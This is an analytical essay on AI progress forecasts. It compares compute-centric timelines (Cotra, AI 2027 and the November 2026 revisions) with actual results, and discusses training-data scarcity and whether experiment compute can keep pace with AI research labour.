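Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on operations per dollar, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They ignored changes in the length of training runs. Their large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by about 30 percent a year, whereas Epoch puts the rate at 200 percent.

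| Yearly growth | Assumed | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training run | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is what remains after dividing the assumed total, 3.6, by the 1.3 for algorithms.

Astral Codex Ten describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude, a trillion-fold increase in effective compute. Cotra's simulation is more complicated than this, but at a constant growth rate

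Years needed = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

The forecast is 22 years with the assumed growth rate and 12 years with Epoch's. Correcting only physical compute would shorten it to 18 years, while correcting only algorithmic efficiency would shorten it to 13, so algorithms account for most of the error. When Crox put all of Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved to 2030.

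Cotra based her estimate mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each performed as well as the 2012 model AlexNet. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, and the requirement halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet work directly on reducing the computation needed to train transformative AI. She also thought transformative AI might require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

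Without that discount, the simple calculation gives 18 years instead of 22. The rest of the error in the estimate of algorithmic progress came from the evidence itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, matching an old image classifier was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while frontier AI methods had much more room to improve. That may be only part of the explanation. The cost of matching GPT-2, also an old standard, fell about 2.5-fold a year, so the difference between images and language may matter as much as the difference between easy and hard tasks.

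Cotra gave algorithms their own growth rate, but it was too low, so her forecast of AI progress came out too slow. The forecast in the electric car example was too high because the forecaster expected too much growth in chargers. Both errors can happen when a forecaster studies one input closely and guesses at the rest. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and she expected many readers to want a different number.

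Cotra's critics mostly argued about the anchors, some of which were strange. To estimate the computation in evolution, for example, she counted nematode worms and treated all other animals as negligible. But the highest and lowest anchors largely cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours or days, hardly changes the result. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, but his main objection concerned Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly predicted faster algorithmic progress, though he had two more years of data than Cotra. He also thought the model was overconfident, and it did give less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

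The corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast. Crox's comparison covers how fast effective compute grew, but nobody has been able to check how much effective compute AGI requires.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with many dated predictions. In it, AI systems take over coding and then reach superintelligence, all in 2027. The team later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". If the team's medians were right, events should move more slowly than in the scenario.

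In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. Preliminary data in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75 percent, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65 percent figure by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would already have given 75 percent in February.

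The categories differed widely:

- **Benchmarks:** The scenario had AI reaching 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best score was 74.5 percent.
- **Time horizons:** These grew at 66 percent of the pace on the authors' published graph, which contained an error. Compared with a typical run of the model behind the graph, the pace was 104 percent.
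- **Money:** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after a company in the scenario did.
- **Compute:** Growth was mostly on pace, except possibly in the largest training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.
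- **Research speed-up:** AI was accelerating AI research much less than predicted, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much it helped in early 2025.

Research speed-up matters most because the scenario's later events depend on AI improving AI. The newsletter Second Thoughts noted that the speed-up was only 17 percent of what was predicted, and objected that the overall grade mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find the systems useful, but those systems may still do little to speed up research.

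Benchmarks can also exaggerate what AI does at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Task lengths estimated from METR's benchmark were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Task lengths forecast in AI 2027 were more than 100 times those at both companies. The two measurements are not strictly comparable, because employees choose what to hand to an AI system and their projects are messier than test questions. Even so, a forecaster who treats benchmark time horizons as a measure of research ability could be far too optimistic.

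### The November 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier since AI 2027. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. The following spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because time horizons had been growing faster than they expected. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

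The largest change came on November 10, after METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. On this measure, events were now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February the same team had estimated that research speed-up was far behind the scenario, so either the situation changed very quickly or at least one of the estimates was poor.

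All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as AI so good that a company would rather have it without any human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo previously gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

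They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. They also kept only the existing model's simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. This last method relies on the few simulations that happened to fit, from a model whose predictions had just been badly wrong. The dates moved later when they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May.

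Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the old model's parameters and its structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. There is some reason to suspect that the old model set a bottleneck too tight. The December 2025 model had moved the date later partly by adding experiment compute as an input and assuming a smaller boost from partly automated research, and the size of that boost surprised the group in November.

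Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labour, labour and compute together make up total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. He concluded that the first step was much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate gain in capability had produced a large gain in labour. He changed his mind only a little about the second step. AI labour had roughly doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of compute getting in the way, which he thinks rules out the strongest bottleneck views among economists. But a shortage could still appear later, which he had always considered more plausible than an early one. On this reading, the model mainly underestimated how quickly AI would become a useful researcher, and it could still be right about the bottleneck.

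Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions whether AI labour caused most of the acceleration. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain a large part of it, but did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers, so AI labour and experiment compute probably rose together. In a model Tadepalli cites, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. This would not explain all of the acceleration, but it would put AI's share below 80 percent.

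Other forecasters reacted differently from one another. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in its report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thought many people were belatedly catching up with what AI companies had been telling them for months.

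### Eighteen months of forecasts by different groups

Forecasters who do not use compute-centric models did worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with the results. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

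| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
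| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. Progress in mathematics surprised forecasters most. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

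Todd attributes his own errors to how he extrapolated trends, not to bottlenecks. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not appreciate that on a logarithmic trend, a benchmark score that rises from 2 to 4 percent will later rise from 10 to 20 percent in the same amount of time, rather than from 10 to 12.

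Some forecasts did not underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, close to the actual 40.7 percent. The median was also close on a test of AI research engineering, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. On SWE-bench Verified it was too high, at 88 percent when the actual score was 81 percent. These respondents expected a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd later forecast for the end of 2026, so ranking whole groups hides large differences between forecasters.

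Some apparent misses are also hard to judge. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60 percent range of 15 to 40. By March she considered this much too conservative, because METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But METR's benchmark had few tasks that long, and the margin of error on its measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was wide enough to contain her whole range for December.

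The forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) sees a similar split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions mostly came true, including one for the size of the largest training run in 2024, but its predictions about politics and culture mostly did not. A good record on AI capabilities therefore gives limited support to forecasts of AI's effects on the rest of the world.

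### Inputs that grew together

Compute-centric forecasters have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, but nearly every input was growing in those years. Companies spent more, chips became cheaper to use, methods improved and research teams expanded. Under the production functions discussed earlier, inputs growing in step is compatible with any elasticity of substitution, so the forecasts' record would look the same even if compute and research labour were strict complements.

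The largest training run may be a partial exception. If Lifland and Kokotajlo's guess about GPT-4.5 is right, it hardly grew during the rest of 2025, yet AI capabilities kept improving quickly. Compute-centric models use the size of that run to predict when a capability will arrive, so they should have predicted a slowdown unless algorithmic efficiency made up the difference. Companies had shifted compute to other uses while the total kept rising. These included reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, and letting models work longer on each answer. This gives some support to the view that developers will get around a limit, but it doesn't show how they would manage if total compute stopped growing.

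The forecasts also cover areas where no one has tested them. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence concerns AI research, a field with plentiful data and quick feedback. AI that outperforms experts at every job may need data from fields with little data and slow feedback, and people who expect slow progress mostly argue about the move from AI research to those fields.

The assumption that other inputs keep pace may go untested for some time. In OpenAI's spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028, and the AI Futures Project now expects its Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. If both are right, the forecast will come true while compute is still growing fast, and we won't have learned whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

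## Has training data limited what more compute can do?

Most compute-centric forecasting models either ignore training data or assume it grows in step with something else. Researchers who study scaling laws have measured how much data language models need, and in 2022 they found that developers had been using far too little.

A language model learns to predict the next token, a fragment of text that averages about four-fifths of an English word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

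Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A developer with more compute has to decide how to divide it between a larger model and more text.

### The 2022 correction

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) concluded that developers should use most of any additional compute to train a larger model. It estimated that a developer with 100 times as much compute should make the model about 29 times as large but use only 3.5 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens.

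Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion: with 100 times the compute, both should grow tenfold. They tested this by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher and other large models on a wide range of tests.

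Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the earlier error to the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text changes the model. Developers lower it as training goes on. Kaplan's team had taken some results from partway through long runs, before the rate came down, which made training on less text look worse than it is. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the difference to small test models and a parameter count that left out the part of the model that represents its vocabulary.

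Kaplan and colleagues warned that returns diminish if either model size or data stays fixed while the other grows. But they underestimated how much data a larger model needs, and for about two years developers trained the largest models on too little text, even though they could easily have used more.

### A hundred times the compute and the same text

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and data:

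Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The published constants were off, mainly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated them again from the paper's plotted results:

Loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies this formula to Chinchilla and to three larger models.

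| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 100 times the compute, data in step | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 100 times the compute, same data | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.909 | 0.092 |
| Unlimited compute, same data | Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 1.892 | 0.075 |

With no new text, the hundredfold increase in compute still brings about three-quarters of the improvement it would bring if data grew in step with compute. A second hundredfold increase would bring only about a third of the improvement it would bring with matching data growth. Unlimited compute with the same text would improve the model no more than a 60-fold increase in compute with matching data growth. Because the exponents for model size and data are so close, the formula is nearly a constant elasticity of substitution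 (CES) function with an elasticity (σ) of about 0.74, which makes model size and data complements. In the terms of *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), training goes from compute-bound to data-bound as compute grows and the text stays the same.

These figures are extrapolated from a formula based on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters that saw each piece of text only once. The same drop in loss can also mean a large or small change in what a model can do.

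### When will public text run out?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text by about 2026. The revised paper (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024) forecast that they would use up the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Fortune (2024) attributed the later date to techniques that make better use of existing data, including training on the same text several times. The revision also relied on experiments in which carefully filtered web pages made better training material than hand-picked collections.

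The team estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that 10 to 40 percent of it is good enough to use and that repeating this part in training can increase its effective size three- to fivefold. This gave an effective stock of roughly 300 to 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, so even a tenfold error in the stock would move the date by only about two and a half years.

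The forecast of demand has held up so far. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and the forecast 2.4-fold growth would bring that to 36 trillion in 2025. That year Alibaba's Qwen 3 used 36 trillion, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout used 40 trillion. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes repeating text as standard practice, so scarcity has begun to affect how developers train models. It hasn't visibly slowed AI progress as a whole, which sped up in 2026.

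Villalobos and colleagues thought that developers would probably keep making progress after the text ran out, by using synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient methods.

### Repeating text and finding more of it

If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a one-off increase in supply does not last long:

Years gained = ln(increase) / ln(2.4)

Doubling the supply gains less than ten months.

Repetition is the easiest way to get more from existing text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to see how well it works. One model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of an equally large model that saw 178 billion different tokens once. They described the diminishing value of repeats with the formula

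D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the equivalent amount of fresh text. "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimates R\*, which sets how quickly repeats lose value, at about 15. Four passes over a text are then worth as much as 3.7 times that amount of fresh text, sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

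The formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition, because extra passes can make a model worse. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared repeated runs with a single pass over the same text where they could, and about a quarter of those repeated runs ended with a higher loss. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as fresh text. Repeats fell to half the value of fresh text after about four to ten passes, depending on how many tokens the model saw per parameter. With 500 million different tokens, their fitted curves put the best result at 164 million parameters and about five passes. More compute beyond that point raised the loss, however they divided it between model size and passes.

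Better training methods can get more out of a fixed amount of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. They increased weight decay, a standard way to discourage a model from memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual strength, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. According to their fitted curves, the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result, even with unlimited compute. In another test, they continued training existing models on mathematical text, and 4 billion tokens with repetition and averaging beat 73 billion tokens used in the ordinary way. They expect the gains to persist at larger scale, but Llama 4 Scout's training set, at 40 trillion tokens, is 200,000 times the size of their web text sample.

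Developers can also train on more than public prose. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in computer code doubled the effective amount of text, even for tasks that involved only ordinary language. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, which they thought too little to prevent a shortage. Posts on closed platforms and private messages would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but training on them would violate people's privacy. Paying ten million people to type full-time could produce 70 trillion words a year, but it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

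| Source of relief | Increase in effective text | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the same text | 3.7-fold | 1.5 |
| Adding code | 2-fold | 0.8 |
| Adding all images and video, if as useful as text | 4.2-fold | 1.6 |
| Stronger weight decay and averaged models, with unlimited compute | 5.2-fold | 1.9 |

If the gains multiplied, together they would last almost six years. The experiments don't show that the gains multiply, and the forecast of 2028 already allows for repeating data.

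### Text written by AI

AI systems can generate more text than anyone could use. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues described the evidence as mixed on whether other models can learn anything new from this text. When successive models train on the output of earlier ones, their own output becomes more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text reduces the damage.

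Kim and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they trained one model to imitate another of the same size and design, and the loss went down. A teacher model therefore doesn't have to be larger than its student to be useful. But they used small models, and their result doesn't show how many times developers could repeat the process.

Synthetic data has worked best where a program can reject mistakes. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, entirely on synthetic geometry examples.

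### Practice on problems with checkable answers

In one form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. More compute allows more attempts, so it can partly replace training text. Developers still need suitable problems and reliable checks, which are easiest to find in mathematics and programming.

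In 2025 the forecaster Vladimir Nesov argued in *Slowdown After 2028* that reinforcement learning might mostly bring out abilities the model already has. He cited an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, so many attempts reveal abilities that a model rarely shows. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their original versions when they had only a few attempts. But the original versions overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. The training had apparently made the models more reliable without widening the range of problems they could solve.

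Nesov accepted that much more compute might produce new abilities, as it had for AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Progress in mathematics since then suggests any ceiling is high. The best score on FrontierMath more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026. Developers also improved the underlying models during that time, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

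Forecasts of AI's wider effects depend on whether practice on checkable problems also improves work that is hard to check, such as legal strategy or choosing a research question. The evidence is indirect, partly because developers have published little about how the benefits of reinforcement learning grow with scale, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Cunningham and colleagues also report that recent models usually beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but passed few tests of complex debugging. A program can often check debugging too, so checkability can't be the only thing that determines how well models do.

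Naam found that AI completes much shorter research tasks inside companies than benchmarks suggest, so its skills may carry over only partly from benchmarks to real work, though the two measurements are not strictly comparable. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that more of those skills carry over, because AI research involves judgment as well as programming. But Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making models run efficiently, where researchers can easily check results, than with designing new kinds of model. AI could therefore greatly speed up AI research before it improves much at most other jobs.

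### Do better methods mostly stretch data?

The argument that data will not be a bottleneck relies on algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that most of this progress is "data-augmenting", meaning new methods let a model learn more from each token, as if the training set had grown.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect has to be. Kim and colleagues put annual growth at fourfold for pretraining compute and 3 percent for web text. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that methods improve threefold a year. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. For balanced growth, effective model size and effective data should each grow by the square root of 12, about 3.5-fold. If all the improvement in methods goes toward stretching data, effective data grows 3.1-fold, which is nearly enough. If the improvement is split equally between stretching data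 and stretching model size, effective data grows only 1.8-fold, and the gap widens every year.

Past progress may be a poor guide to that division. Hoffmann and colleagues found a better balance between model size and data, which counts as algorithmic progress because it reduced the compute needed for a given result. But it did so by using more text, and developers can't repeat that kind of improvement when text is scarce.

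### Sparse models need more text

Nesov's argument that data will be a bottleneck starts from the design of current models. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, so only the parameters in use, called active parameters, require compute. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that sparser models reach a lower loss for the same compute, and that the best ones have more total parameters but fewer active ones. A model with fewer active parameters can be trained on more tokens with the same compute. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern.

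Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and Meta later found that about 40 was best for Llama 3. Nesov calculated that a sparse model needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter if an eighth of it is active, and six times as many if a thirty-second is active. This gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter. If r is that ratio,

Tokens needed = √(r × compute / 6)

| Tokens per active parameter | Run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations (2026) | Run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations (2028–29) |
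|---|---|---|
| 20 | 115 trillion | 410 trillion |
| 120 | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| 240 | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Repeating 40 trillion tokens five times would provide half the data needed to train the sparsest 2026 model. For the 2028–29 model, a developer could repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but Nesov doubted that this would work well. He also expected growth in spending on compute to slow after 2028, so data and spending would both fall behind at about the same time.

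Jha and colleagues have since tested how well sparse models learn from repeated text. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, could repeat text about eight times with little harm, but sparse models began to get worse at four. Sparse models still beat dense ones with the same number of active parameters at up to 16 passes, but did worse than them at 32. Fourteen passes would therefore still leave sparse models ahead, though by less. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, kept them ahead beyond 64 passes. No method fully matched fresh text, and the largest models in the experiment had only a billion active parameters.

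Developers who run short of text can also compensate with more compute by making their models less sparse. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that denser models preserve reasoning ability better when data is limited, while sparser models keep their advantage when data is plentiful.

A shortage of training text also worsens results gradually. Suppose a developer has a quarter of the ideal number of tokens and uses the same total compute to train a model four times as large. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, which describes dense models, that model would be about as good as one trained with half the compute and the ideal number of tokens. If frontier compute grows 3.55-fold a year, the rate Nesov gives, the shortage would delay the developer by about six months. The delay would grow with the shortage.

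### What each side would expect to see

If better methods mostly help models learn more from the same data, the number of unique tokens in training sets could level off over the next few years without slowing progress. Models would have to learn about three times as much from each token as the year before, and they would keep improving at law, management and other work that is hard to check.

If data becomes a bottleneck, developers will repeat text more often, make their models denser, or move compute from text to video and reinforcement learning. Models would keep improving quickly at mathematics and programming, but would fall behind in fields with little text and few reliable checks. Nesov argues that the main slowdown will come after 2028. One reader of his essay thought the slowdown wouldn't be obvious until 2031 or 2032, because companies would still be learning to use computers they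 had already bought. Rapid progress on programming tests before then would fit both positions, so fields where results are hard to check will provide better evidence.

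## Can experiments keep up with AI systems that do research?

AI developers may run short of compute for experiments as well as text. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train models with and without the change to see whether it helps. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs.

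AI systems can now do part of a researcher's work, and a company can run as many copies of them as its chips allow. Suppose research labour grows 100-fold while the compute for experiments stays the same. Optimists expect research to speed up enormously, because more thought can replace some experiments, as researchers design better ones, drop unpromising ones and learn more from small models. Sceptics expect little speed-up, because someone eventually has to test each idea, and large tests need a lot of compute however clever the researcher is. The two sides disagree about the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and experiment compute.

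### When progress keeps accelerating

Whitfill and Wu worked out how the outcome depends on σ. They start from the moment when AI can fully replace human AI researchers, hold all hardware fixed, and ask whether algorithms then improve faster and faster without limit. That would be a software intelligence explosion. Their equation has the same form as GATE's, but with separate inputs for compute and labour:

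Growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × F(K, L)^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is a CES function of experiment compute (K) and research labour (L). As in GATE, λ measures how well extra effort turns into extra research, and progress gets harder as methods improve if β is positive.

The feedback comes through L. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress keeps accelerating if the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

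| σ between labour and experiment compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | β < 0 |
| Exactly 1 | λ × (1 − γ) > β |
| Above 1 | λ > β |

γ is the weight of experiment compute in F. As an example, let λ be 1, β be 0.6 and γ be 0.5, with AI researchers already far outnumbering people. When efficiency doubles, the greater difficulty of finding ideas would by itself cut the growth rate by 34 percent. If σ is above 1, research effort eventually doubles too, and the growth rate ends up 32 percent higher than before. If σ is exactly 1, effort rises 1.41-fold and the growth rate falls by 7 percent. If σ is below 1, effort eventually gets close to its ceiling, and the growth rate falls by almost the full 34 percent.

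With σ below 1, an explosion therefore requires a negative β, which means ideas get easier to find as methods improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

These conditions describe what happens in the long run. If σ is 0.91, for example, research effort could still grow about a thousandfold before reaching its ceiling. That much growth could transform AI without meeting the definition of an explosion.

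### Two estimates from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, in each case up to 2024. They report 27 firm-years, each covering one company in one year, although the periods they list add up to 25. They then looked at how companies responded as computation became cheaper relative to researchers' pay:

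ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If σ is 1, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute leads companies to use ten times as much of it per employee. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies they would use about 380 times as much. On this evidence, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a software intelligence explosion is possible if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

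But larger models may need larger experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of experiments that a company could run at the size of its frontier models. Although computation became cheaper, the models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This version adds a term to the right-hand side of the regression:

(1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

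Now the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more frontier-size experiments.

The second result is fragile because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and every year. The number of frontier-size experiments depends on research compute divided by training compute, so this ratio was always a third in their data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the fit accounts for 98 percent of the variation. Once it cancels out, the left-hand side contains only staff numbers. The estimate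 of σ then comes from how hiring changed with prices, and contains no information about whether companies ran more or fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

The ratio of experiment compute to training compute is also in doubt. If OpenAI spent 90 percent of its research and development compute on experiments in 2024, it used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs, not a third as much. The two figures may be based on different ways of dividing up the spending. An error of the same factor every year would not change the estimate of σ, but an error that drifted over the decade would.

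The first estimate is not much more reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. The condition for an explosion is much stricter when σ is below 1, though they call the results qualitatively similar. With data from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The first regression also attributes all of the increase in compute per employee to falling prices, but companies would have had another reason to use more compute, because they discovered in the same years how much better larger models worked.

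Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now describe these findings as inconclusive.

### What other models assume

Forecasters still have to choose a value for σ. The AI Futures Model uses about 0.87, which makes coding labour and experiment compute mild complements. With equal weights and fixed compute, a 100-fold increase in labour would raise output 6.7-fold, compared with 10-fold at σ = 1. Further increases in labour could raise output to a maximum of nearly 90 times its original level.

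That ceiling applies only to how many experiments researchers can run. The model multiplies the result by research taste, which compute doesn't limit. So progress can keep accelerating even with σ below 1, if AI systems keep getting better at deciding what to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite some evidence that they are. In an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

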